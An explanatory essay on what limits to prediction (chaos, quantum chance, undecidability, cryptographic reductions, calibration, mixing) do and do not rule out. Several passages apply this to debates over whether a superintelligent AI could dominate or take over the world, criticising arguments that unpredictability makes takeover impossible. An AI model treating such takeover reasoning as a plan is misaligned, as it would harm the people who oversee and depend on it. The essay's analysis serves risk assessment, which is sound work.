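# What limits on prediction do and do not rule out

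## What a limit on prediction claims

A limit on prediction is a result showing that no method can make a certain forecast, or that none can make it beyond a certain date or with less than a certain amount of resources. Physics, meteorology and computer science all have well-established examples. People also use these limits as premises in arguments about other subjects, including artificial intelligence. Some writers conclude from them that no machine could dominate or gravely harm the world, and others that nobody could ever show a machine to be safe. Whether either conclusion follows depends on exactly what the limit rules out. Discussions of these limits usually start with a writer who thought there were none in principle.

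In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), which grew out of a lecture of 1795, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and that could do the calculations. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. His evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one object and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would alter its path, and the comet returned in 1759. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance.

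Laplace's claim in this passage assumes complete knowledge of the present, laws under which the present fixes the future, and unlimited power to calculate. Readers often miss these conditions and take the passage as a promise that enough intelligence would foresee everything. Laplace expected the human mind to remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described, and the passage opens a book about probability, which he thought people need because their knowledge is partial. Each of the limits that later scientists found removes at least one of his three assumptions.

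### Kinds of prediction

An exact prediction specifies which particular event will occur, to a stated precision. "It will rain in this town tomorrow afternoon" is an exact prediction, and forecasters are good at making predictions like it. For the afternoon of 9 May next year, they can do no better than the town's records, which might show rain on four early-May afternoons in ten. That "four in ten" is a statistical forecast, which gives the frequency or probability of each kind of outcome. The town's average rainfall for May is another, and an engineer can use it to plan a reservoir even though nobody knows which days will be wet. The prediction horizon is the point past which a forecast for a particular day is no more accurate than the long-run average. In this example, it falls somewhere between tomorrow and next May.

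How far ahead a forecast stays useful depends on what it predicts and how its accuracy is measured. Meteorologists commonly correlate the forecast's departures from the seasonal normal with the real departures, and count the forecast as useful until the correlation drops below 0.6. By that standard, an AI model trained on weather records could forecast the large-scale pressure pattern a few miles up for 9.1 days (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, 2026). For the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a vast pattern of cloud and wind that travels around the tropics, *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) gives a horizon of around 20 days in a simple statistical model and about 40 in a physics-based one. Those two figures measure how well each model could forecast its own behaviour, so they probably overstate how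 far ahead the real oscillation can be forecast. Still, "the weather is unpredictable after two weeks" is at best shorthand for several different limits.

The evidence for the two-week figure is weaker than its fame suggests. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report's extrapolation from an early model of the atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days. Later work put the limit somewhere between 15 and 23 days, depending on the region and the method. Vonich and Hakim used the weather that actually followed to adjust the starting state of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until the forecast came out right. Forecasts from the adjusted states stayed useful for 27.5 days on average. Part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults: at four days the adjusted states cut the error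 by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in a different model. Because the method requires knowing the later weather, it doesn't let forecasters predict further ahead today, but the result weakens the case for a natural limit at two weeks.

A limit on prediction may also apply to only one method of doing a task. By one older estimate, forecasting the weather purely from past data would take about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records. AI models now do it with about 40 years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. One is that the older studies assumed a forecaster who searches the records for the past day most like today. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for getting from one day's weather to the next, so the estimate does not apply to them.

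### Where the limits come from

The most familiar limit on prediction comes from imperfect measurement of a chaotic system. Such a system follows fixed rules, but small differences between starting states grow exponentially, at an average rate called the Lyapunov exponent. Better instruments therefore extend forecasts only a little. If errors double daily, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds about three days to the forecast, and the next tenfold improvement adds only about three more. Heninger (2023) calculated in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that an error the size of an atom grows as large as the table's disks within 12 bounces.

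Quantum chance contradicts a different assumption of Laplace's, that the present fixes the future. On the standard reading of quantum theory, a physicist can predict how long half of a lump of radium will take to decay, but nobody can predict when a given atom will decay. The theory also limits how precisely anyone can measure a particle's position and momentum together, so even the best instruments would leave some uncertainty for chaos to amplify.

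Undecidability is stranger, because it limits prediction even with perfect knowledge of the system. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Given such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes a physical counterpart that Cris Moore, then a graduate student, designed on paper in 1990, in which a ball bounces among bumpers in a way that mimics a computer. No general method can therefore determine whether the ball ever gets out of the box. Someone might well work out the answer for one particular arrangement of bumpers, because the proof rules out only a method that works for all of them. The proof also requires something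 infinite in the system, in this case a starting position with endless decimal places.

The remaining source of limits is the amount of computation a prediction requires. A problem is intractable when a method exists in principle but the work grows too fast with the size of the problem. Breaking a very large number into its prime factors seems to be intractable for ordinary computers. People have searched for a fast method for about fifty years without finding one, although nobody has proved that none exists. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) applies this idea to forecasting and argues that no classical algorithm, including AI, can predict how some heavily engineered quantum systems behave. This limit applies only to classical computers, and a quantum computer might be able to make the prediction.

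### The argument under test

The argument that people build on these limits has three lines:

1. Outcome B requires prediction A.
2. Prediction A is impossible.
3. So outcome B is impossible.

The argument's form is valid, so if lines 1 and 2 are true, line 3 is too. But a theorem about chaos or computation supports only line 2. Turing's proof, for example, is not about taking over the world or safety. Line 1 needs separate support, which would be a reason to think that B cannot come about without A.

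A couple planning an outdoor wedding for 9 May next year cannot find out whether it will rain that day, but they can keep their guests dry without knowing, by hiring a tent. A gambler who wants to bet on that afternoon's weather against a bookmaker who knows the town's records, and to win more often than the records allow, does need the forecast. Since she cannot get it, she cannot carry out her plan. The meteorology is the same in both cases, but line 1 holds only for the gambler, and we learn that by looking at how weddings and bets work.

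The argument also fails if A means different things in lines 1 and 2. Line 1 sounds obvious when A means "a fair idea of what will happen next", because nearly every plan requires some prediction. The results behind line 2 concern much more demanding tasks: predicting the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead, predicting the moment when a single atom decays, or giving a verdict on every possible program. To reach line 3, someone has to show that B requires one of these harder tasks.

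Both problems are easy to see in a version of the argument from an undated article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Outcome B is a supreme, unstoppable and indefinitely growing artificial intelligence. The argument is that such an AI would "by definition" need to predict the future accurately, because intelligence includes solving problems, which includes planning, which means anticipating what will happen. Line 2 is based on physics, with radioactive decay, the uncertainty principle and the limits of weather forecasting as the examples. The conclusion is that a growing intelligence would reach a point where its predictions could not improve and would stop growing there, so "there is no risk of a runaway AI".

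Planning requires anticipation, but people routinely plan with forecasts that are short-range, rough or statistical. Engineers run nuclear reactors without knowing when any given atom will split. The article gives the example that an AI system could not outsmart humans by exploiting extremely accurate long-term weather forecasts. That is very likely true, but little follows from it, because humans don't have those forecasts either and a system only has to be better than humans to outsmart them. A system whose predictions stop improving could also still be a risk, since it could already be dangerous at that level.

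The article then raises an objection to its own argument: the universe may be deterministic after all, as Einstein suspected, and a sufficiently advanced intelligence might uncover the hidden variables. It ends by recommending caution. But the objection, like the original argument, concerns line 2. Both assume that the danger depends on whether the universe is predictable, and the article doesn't consider whether a dangerous machine would need it to be.

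Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, make a more careful case, which critics sometimes treat as the cruder one. The essay introduces an investigation by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They challenge the assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform humans at practically everything. By "superintelligence" they mean something with as much thinking power, memory and computing hardware as one likes, limited only by the laws of physics. They point out that a task can leave little room above human skill either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no intelligence can be very good at it. They argue that chaos makes some tasks hard in this way. They call these limits "ceilings" and claim them for some abilities, while granting that many other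 tasks leave ample room above the human level.

They say this "does not mean that intelligence becomes useless". In relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics stay predictable even when the exact course does not, and a superintelligence might be better than people at working them out. In messier systems, even the statistics can shift unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, and that this "might" make it harder for a machine to gain precise, long-term control over a person. A companion page, AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), calls the strong claim that nobody could reliably predict a particular person's long-run behaviour "clearly false", because people already predict some of it well in advance. Another, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), criticizes stories in which an AI system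 alters someone's tone of voice and so sets off a long, exactly foreseen chain of events.

This holds up as a claim about ceilings on particular skills. Heninger and Johnson go further and say that, without better predictions to plan on, intelligence becomes "much less useful". How much less depends on the share of useful or harmful work that relies on exact long-range forecasts, and chaos theory doesn't determine that share. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an online essay that uses the same pinball example, challenges this further claim. It accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that those limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over. The disagreement is over line 1, which concerns what a takeover would require, so a sharper theorem about pinball would not settle it.

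## When an impossibility carries over to another task

The impossibility of a prediction A rules out an outcome B only if anyone who could achieve B could use that ability to make the prediction. Mathematicians call a proof of this a reduction. It assumes that someone can achieve B, then shows how they could make prediction A using that ability and steps anyone could carry out. Since nobody can make prediction A, nobody can achieve B either.

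One way to look for a reduction is to imagine a machine that does B perfectly and ask whether its owner could use it to do A. Suppose the gambler who wanted to bet on the afternoon of 9 May next year had a machine that always picked the winning side. She would know from its pick whether it was going to rain. Nobody can have that forecast a year ahead, so nobody can build the machine. The couple's wedding tent also does its job, but they can't use it to find out whether it will rain, so this argument doesn't rule out the tent.

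To show that B is impossible without A, someone has to show that every way of achieving B would also deliver A. People often draw that conclusion after showing only that A would be enough for B, which leaves open other ways of achieving B. For example, a forecast would let a couple choose a dry day for an outdoor event, but without one they could still use a tent.

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* gives an example from codebreaking. A Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and a reverse Caesar does the same with the alphabet running backwards. Codebreakers sometimes reverse the alphabet in a message written in reverse Caesar, which turns it into an ordinary Caesar that they already know how to solve. Anyone who can break the ordinary cipher can therefore break the reversed one, so a proof that the reversed one was unbreakable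 would also cover the ordinary one. Computer scientists use the same method to extend Turing's result about halting to many other questions about programs.

### Reading, tampering and blocking

The one-time pad is a cipher with a proof of perfect secrecy, but the proof covers less than people tend to assume. The sender and receiver share a key, a secret string of random bits (0s and 1s) as long as the message. The sender compares the message with the key bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. With the message 0110 and the key 1011, the ciphertext is 1101. The receiver compares the ciphertext with the key in the same way and gets 0110 back.

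An eavesdropper who intercepts 1101 knows that the message is one of the sixteen possible four-bit strings. For each of the sixteen, exactly one key would have produced 1101, and all sixteen keys were equally likely, so the ciphertext fits every message equally well. Trying all the keys doesn't help, because it produces a list of all sixteen messages. Shannon defined perfect secrecy to mean that intercepting the ciphertext doesn't change the probabilities the eavesdropper assigns to the messages. If she thought there was an 80% chance that the message was 0110, she still thinks so. The proof holds even if she has unlimited time and manpower.

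Perfect secrecy also rules out some tasks other than reading the message. As Shannon noted, the eavesdropper cannot improve any action that depends on what the ciphertext contains. Suppose the four bits tell a convoy which of sixteen equally likely mountain passes to use. If intercepting the ciphertext let her ambush the convoy at the right pass more than one time in sixteen, she would have learned something about the message, which perfect secrecy makes impossible.

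It does not carry over to tampering. If the eavesdropper can alter the ciphertext, she can flip its first bit and turn 1101 into 0101. The receiver compares this with the key and reads 1110. The eavesdropper knows neither the original message nor the altered one, but she knows that the first bit is now the opposite of what the sender wrote. Shannon suggested using a perfect system for "yes" or "no" messages, which take a single bit. By flipping that bit, the eavesdropper can reverse every answer without learning any of them. She can also cut the line so that nothing arrives.

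Someone who cannot read a message may still be able to alter it in a useful way. Packt's *What cryptographic guarantees does encryption provide?*, a section of a cryptography textbook, uses the one-time pad to show this and calls the opposite idea "completely wrong". In the three-line argument, the mistake is in line 1, which claims that tampering requires reading.

Some tampering does require knowing the message. Suppose the eavesdropper wants the receiver to read 0000. The only ciphertext that decrypts to 0000 is 1011, which is the key itself. If she could reliably find it, she could compare it with the intercepted 1101 and recover the original message, 0110. So anyone who could reliably replace an unknown message with a chosen one could also read the original, which Shannon's theorem rules out. The eavesdropper can still change what the receiver reads, but she can't reliably choose the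 result unless she already knows the message.

| What the eavesdropper does | Ciphertext that arrives | What the receiver reads | Does she need to know the message? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1101 | 0110 | No |
| Flips the first bit | 0101 | 1110 | No |
| Substitutes 0000 | 1011 | 0000 | Yes |
| Cuts the line | None | Nothing | No |

Protection against tampering needs a separate design and proof. Shafarenko, a researcher at the University of Hertfordshire, has constructed a variant of the pad in which any change to the ciphertext scrambles the message extensively and unpredictably. If the sender builds a recognisable pattern into every message, the receiver can detect tampering, although the eavesdropper can still cut the line.

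### A cipher whose security rests on prediction

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. In practice, people who exchange a lot of messages would have to exchange just as much key. Many everyday ciphers avoid this by stretching a short key into a long string of pseudorandom bits, which look random but are generated by a fixed procedure. The sender uses that string in place of the pad. The secrecy is no longer perfect, because an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every short key until one gave sensible text. Lecture slides from UMass describe modern ciphers as relying on "the computational difficulty of breaking" them.

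Cryptographers use a reduction to argue that this kind of cipher is secure. Prediction A is now predicting the next bit of the pseudorandom string from all the bits before it, and outcome B is reading the messages. They assume that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can do A noticeably better than by tossing a coin. The computer scientist Andrew Yao supplied the main step of the proof that anyone who could do B could also do A.

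Suppose an eavesdropper chooses two messages of 1,000 bits each, the sender encrypts one of them at random, and she can tell from the ciphertext which one it was 60% of the time. The proof turns her into a predictor as follows:

1. Replace the pseudorandom string with 1,000 coin tosses. The cipher is now a one-time pad, so her success rate drops to exactly 50%.
2. Put the pseudorandom bits back one at a time, starting from the left. By the time all 1,000 are back, her success rate has risen from 50% to 60%. At least one of the replacements must therefore have raised it by 0.01 percentage points or more. Say it was the 401st.
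3. To predict bit 401 from the first 400, guess it with a coin toss and fill in the remaining 599 bits with more tosses. Encrypt one of her two messages with this string and ask her which it was. If she answers correctly, keep the guess, and if she answers wrongly, reverse it.

She does slightly better when bit 401 is the genuine one, so a right answer from her is weak evidence that the guess was right. This makes the prediction correct at least 50.01% of the time. Anyone who can read the messages can therefore be used to predict the bits, so if nobody can predict the bits, nobody can read the messages.

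This limit does transfer, but it requires a stronger assumption. An edge of ten percentage points in reading became an edge of a hundredth of a point in prediction, so cryptographers have to assume that nobody can predict with even that small an edge. As with factoring, nobody has proved the assumption for any generator in use.

The proof also covers only an eavesdropper who works from the ciphertext. Someone who steals the key can read everything, but that doesn't help anybody predict pseudorandom bits, so the reduction does not rule out theft. *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a chapter of the textbook Joy of Cryptography, lists the assumptions behind the simple proof for the pad, including that the attacker cannot time the encryption, measure the processor's power use, or make the sender use a key twice. The proof here makes the same assumptions. Using a key twice is especially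 damaging, because comparing the two ciphertexts shows exactly where the two messages differ. American codebreakers in Project Venona read parts of many Soviet messages because the Soviets had used some of their pads twice.

### Conditions to check in a theorem

The proofs in these examples are all correct, but people apply them where their conditions don't hold. Five of a theorem's conditions are worth checking before using it as line 2 of the argument.

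Some theorems rule out only an exact result. Shannon showed that a short key can't give perfect secrecy, but it may still give enough secrecy to defeat any realistic attacker, which is all that most users of everyday ciphers want.

A theorem may also rule out a method that succeeds in every case without ruling out one that succeeds in typical cases, as Turing's does. Such a result would not be enough for cryptography, because a cipher that was unbreakable for a few rare keys and easy to break for the rest would be worthless. The next-bit assumption therefore has to hold for a key chosen at random.

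A proof about what an observer can learn does not limit what a participant can do. The one-time pad's perfect secrecy, for example, does not cover an attacker who can act as well as watch. Lecture notes from UT Austin describe perfect secrecy as protection against a "ciphertext-only" attack, in which the attacker has only the ciphertext.

The number of attempts or the amount of data can matter just as much. A Caesar cipher with a random shift is perfectly secret for a message of one letter. Shannon worked through an example in which an eavesdropper intercepts more and more of a text that begins "creases to". After four letters, two readings were still plausible, and the eavesdropper would have given the wrong one a probability of 63%. After five letters, only the right one was left. Someone who can retry a task may succeed where a single attempt would fail, especially if they can observe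 and correct between attempts.

Finally, a theorem may apply only to people who follow a fixed rule, so it may not hold for someone who makes some choices at random. The best example comes from research on forecasting.

### Calibration and randomised forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Calibration is a natural test of statistical predictions, and statisticians wondered whether a forecaster could be sure of passing it.

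Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, studied forecasters who start with a consistent set of probabilities and update them by the standard rules as each day's weather comes in. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain she will turn out to be calibrated, but he thought it "doubtful although not impossible" that any of them would really be calibrated whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none would be. He let the real chance of rain each day depend on the forecast, using a formula that makes the two always differ. When the forecaster says 80%, for example, the real chance is 20%, so over many such days it rains on about a fifth of them.

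Dawid found a simpler version of the proof, which V'yugin (2008) sets out in a few lines in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*. In this version, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster fails even if the test only sorts her forecasts into low and high. Yet anyone else who knows her rule can easily predict this weather by working out her forecast and expecting the opposite. The theorem shows that every fixed rule has some sequence of weather that defeats it, but it doesn't show that any weather is impossible for everyone to predict.

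How much this matters depends on how common such sequences are, and the answer changes with the way one counts. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, imagines two players who take turns to write the next stretch of the weather record, as long a stretch as they like. One of them wants the forecaster to be calibrated and the other wants to spoil her record. The spoiler can always win. In the branch of mathematics that Belot uses, topology, this makes failure typical and success rare. But by Dawid's theorem the forecaster herself gives all the sequences on which she fails a combined probability of zero. Both results are correct, and neither gives the chance that she will fail on real weather. That depends on which sequences the atmosphere produces, and clouds don't respond to forecasts. (Financial markets do, so the worry is more realistic there.)

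Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the weather. Nature can always find weather on which a forecaster who follows a fixed rule does badly. But they showed that if the forecaster may randomise, she can bring her forecasts as close as she likes to the real frequencies, whatever weather Nature picks.

In one simple procedure, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when she said 40%, and on less than 50% of the days when she said 50%. Today she tosses a weighted coin to decide which of the two to say. If it rains, her record gets worse if she said 40% and better if she said 50%. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. With the right weights, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel in both cases, so Nature can't gain much by choosing either. She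 can always find a neighbouring pair of this kind, or else a forecast whose record is already exact, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days. Finer steps make the remaining error smaller.

Randomising works only under certain conditions. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe the usual opponent as one who sees everything the forecaster does except her random choices. Belot points out that randomising doesn't help if the opponent can see the announced forecast before deciding whether it rains. The gaps between the forecasts the forecaster chooses among must also keep shrinking. V'yugin proved that if these gaps always stay at least 10 percentage points wide, an opponent who knows the probability of each choice can repeatedly push her average error to 2.5 points or more.

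Anyone can pass this test by following a recipe, so passing it is no evidence of knowing anything about the weather. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes that a forecaster who knows nothing can imitate an expert. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a town where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

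Foster and Hart recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the forecast, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. Lower scores are better. The score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days given that forecast. The refinement score measures how mixed the weather was among days given the same forecast, so it is low when the forecaster has separated the wet days from the dry ones. The table also includes a forecaster who separates the days perfectly but gives probabilities that are too cautious.

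| Forecast for wet days | Forecast for dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Of the three forecasters, only the cautious one fails the calibration test, yet she is far more useful than the one who always says 50%. Randomising can drive the calibration score towards zero, but not the refinement score. If each day's weather were an independent coin toss, no forecaster could get a long-run Brier score below 0.25.

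Calibration is still worth having. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that people who act on calibrated forecasts have no regret in the long run, whatever their goals, provided that the stakes are bounded. Suppose that on every day with a 40% forecast, someone did whatever made most sense given a 40% chance of rain. No other single choice for all those days would have served her noticeably better on average. The guarantee is modest. In the town with alternating weather, someone who relies on the constant 50% forecast does the same thing every day and has no regret in this sense, although she either carries an umbrella on every dry day or gets wet on every rainy one.

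### Arguments that prove too much

Checking a reduction or the conditions of a theorem takes some mathematics. A quicker way to test an argument that machines could never achieve something is to apply it to human beings, which requires only some history. If the premises are still as plausible, but people have achieved the thing, then at least one premise is false or the reasoning is invalid. Philosophers say that such an argument proves too much.

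The article in The Conversation, which argued from physics that there is no risk of a runaway AI, has this problem. If we replace the machine with human beings, the same premises imply that no species could dominate the planet, because none can predict the future accurately. But people wiped out the dodo and the passenger pigeon and eradicated smallpox without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead. The check doesn't show which premise is false, but the physics is well established, so it is probably line 1.

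A defender can reply that humanity came to dominate the planet over many thousands of years, by trial and error, against animals that could not organise a defence. A machine that tried to take power from people might get only a few attempts, against opponents who could work out what it was doing. This reply is reasonable, but the argument now depends on the number of attempts and the strength of the opposition, and it needs evidence about both. The better historical comparison is then the conquest of some human societies by others, which limits on forecasting also did not prevent.

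Putting people in the machine's place is a useful check only against general arguments. The claim that a machine cannot read a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad from the ciphertext alone is equally true of people. So is the claim that it cannot forecast the rain on a particular afternoon a year ahead, and so are most of the limits on particular skills that Heninger and Johnson describe. People have never done these things, so their achievements are not evidence against the claims. The failure of a general argument also doesn't show that a machine could dominate the world, because the argument's conclusion may still be true.

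## What stays predictable in a chaotic system

Heninger's pinball calculation for AI Impacts uses only a little geometry to show what chaos rules out. Three disks stand near the top of a pinball table, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each has a radius of 2 cm, and the disks are 5 cm apart. A ball bounces between them, and Heninger asks how many bounces ahead anyone could predict its path.

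Imagine two paths that the ball might be on, running side by side towards the same disk. The distance between them is the error in our knowledge of where the ball is. A bounce enlarges it as follows:

1. The disk is curved, so the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. For a disk of radius R, the angles differ by at least error / R (in radians).
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the directions of the two outgoing paths differ by twice that amount.
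3. The paths spread apart as they cross the distance L to the next disk. When they get there, they are at least 2 × L × error / R apart.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which here is 2 × 5 / 2 = 5. The table below starts with an error of 10<sup>-10</sup> m, about the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
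| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so if one of the two paths hits a disk in the centre, the other misses it.

Heninger simplifies the game to get this result. His table is flat and frictionless, the ball never slows down, and the disks have none of the bumpers that kick the ball away on a real machine. He also assumes we know the ball's initial velocity exactly and are unsure only of its position. He argues that a real game is harder to predict than this one, so the limit applies to real pinball too.

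That is fair for most of the simplifications, but he also treats the ball as a point. The centre of a ball with a radius of 1 cm never comes within 1 cm of a disk, so it moves like a point bouncing between disks of radius 3 cm that are 3 cm apart. His formula then guarantees only that the error doubles with each bounce, and it could take 28 bounces to reach the same size. There is still a limit, but the number 12 depends on the details.

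### Better measurements

The same pattern appears in other chaotic systems. As long as the error is small, it grows on average like this:

error(t) = error(0) × e<sup>λt</sup>

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent. On Heninger's table t counts bounces and λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6. If E is the largest error that a forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays good until

t = ln(E / error(0)) / λ

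Better instruments help so little because the forecast length depends only on the logarithm of the starting error. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more accurately adds ln 1000 / ln 5 = 4.3 bounces to the forecast. Accepting a forecast a thousand times rougher also adds 4.3 bounces, without better instruments. The growth rate matters much more, because a system with half the λ can be forecast twice as far ahead.

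This also makes the argument less sensitive to a weak step in it. Heninger takes the width of an atom as the smallest possible starting error because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the principle is far less strict for something as heavy as a pinball. An 80-gram ball rolling at a metre per second could in theory start with an error more than ten million times smaller than an atom, although the bumps that single atoms make on the disks would matter long before the error got that small. Even a ten-million-fold improvement would add only about ten predictable bounces.

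People often read too much into the formula. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, points out that λ is the average growth rate over an infinite time. Over any shorter period, errors can grow at a different rate or even shrink. One of her examples is a simple model of an animal population. If x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, next year's is 4x(1 − x), so small populations grow and crowded ones crash. Errors in this model double each year on average. The next table shows two populations that start almost equal, as percentages of the maximum.

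| Year | First population | Second population | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30.00 | 30.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 84.00 | 84.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 53.76 | 53.72 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 99.43 | 99.45 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 47.5 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 55.4 | 14.7 | 40.8 |

Between years 2 and 3 the gap between the two populations shrinks to about a third, so a forecast for year 3 is more accurate than one for year 2. By year 12 the sizes of the two populations are unrelated. A forecaster who knows the gap's average growth rate can estimate roughly when her forecasts will fail, but forecasts from some starting points will stay accurate longer than others.

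### Long-run shares

A measurement accurate to 0.01 points is not enough to forecast this population for year 12, but its long-run behaviour is easy to describe. The population is below 50% of its maximum in half of all years, above 0.6% of the maximum in 95% of years, and within 0.025% of the maximum in 1% of years. These percentages of years are the same for almost every starting point.

Mathematicians write μ(B) for the long-run share of a set of states B. Werndl argues that the best definition of chaos is a property called mixing, which connects these shares to forecasts. Suppose someone measures the system now and finds it somewhere in a small range of states A. In a mixing system,

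probability of B at time t, given A now → μ(B) as t grows

This holds for every B and for every A that has some width, as every real measurement does. She compares it to a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water until it is evenly mixed. In the population model, knowing that the population is now between 30.00% and 30.01% is useful for several years. By year 30, it makes almost no difference, because the probability of each range is within a hundredth of a percentage point of its long-run share.

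How this affects a plan depends on the size of μ(B). Suppose the animals are fish, and one fishing fleet can work in any year when the stock is above 0.6% of its maximum. Its owner can know today, without measuring anything, that the fleet has a 95% chance of being able to work in year 30. A second fleet makes money only when the stock is within 0.025% of the maximum. Its chance for year 30 is 1%, and no measurement made today can improve that estimate. If the second fleet doesn't care which year it is, it only has to wait, because such a year comes about once a century on average.

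Mixing prevents a plan from working if it needs an unusual state on a particular distant date, but not if it works in most states or can wait for the right state to occur. Anyone who argues from unpredictability that an outcome "requires prediction" therefore still has to show that it requires an improbable state at a fixed time.

Mixing is a limited guide to the real world because it describes what happens sufficiently far ahead, but not how far ahead that is. Mathematicians have also proved it only for fairly simple systems, and not for the atmosphere. One of those systems is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of moving air.

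### Weather and climate

The atmosphere nevertheless behaves in a similar way. Climate is roughly how often each kind of weather occurs in a given place and season over the long run. On a cold day in January, a forecaster in Chicago can't predict the weather on 15 July, but she can be almost certain that it will be warmer than today. She doesn't need to track the air from day to day, because the height of the sun causes most of the temperature difference between winter and summer. Climate scientists do something similar when they estimate how a change in sunlight or greenhouse gases would alter these frequencies.

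Long-run shares are only useful if they stay stable. Heninger and Johnson expect them to shift unpredictably in messier systems, and mixing does not prevent this, because it assumes that the system's rules never change. The climate is changing, partly because of people, so an engineer who designs a flood wall from a century of river records may find that the "once-a-century" flood now comes more often.

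The shares can also depend on where the system starts. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) describes a chaotic system with two attractors, which are regions that the system settles into and never leaves. Its exact path is unpredictable in both regions, but the starting state determines which region it ends up in. If the regions have different shares, a forecaster who averages over both will be wrong about each. A rough measurement of the starting state may well be enough to tell her which region the system will end up in, unless it starts close to the boundary between the states that lead to each region.

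We therefore have to check, for each system, whether at least its statistics are predictable. This has been proved for the population model. In a society or an economy, where the rules change, past frequencies may be a poor guide even to future frequencies.

### Coarse-graining

A long-run share tells us how often something happens, but not when. Sometimes we can also predict how a summary of the system will change over time, even though we can't predict the details. For example, each molecule of air in an office follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions (*Prediction*, 2010), but a heating engineer can still work out how warm the room will be in an hour. Replacing the full detail of a system with a few summary quantities is called coarse-graining.

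Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how often this works on elementary cellular automata, which are among the simplest systems that behave in complicated ways. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. Some produce dull patterns and others produce what looks like noise. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that most of the complicated ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find the state after a million steps much faster than running all million.

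In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld objected that computational irreducibility matters only to someone who wants to predict every cell. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a summary label, and looked for a rule that could update the labels without using the original cells. They counted a rule as a success only if, for every starting row, running the original rule and then summarising gave exactly the same labels as summarising first and then running the new rule.

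Under rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black when it and both its neighbours are black, or when exactly one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three and labelled a block black only if all three of its cells were black. Under this rule, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side were black at the start.

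The labels follow a very simple rule, number 128, under which every black region shrinks from both ends until it disappears. Someone who knows the starting row can predict when a large black region will disappear without having to simulate the noise around it, but she can't use the labels to determine the colour of a particular cell.

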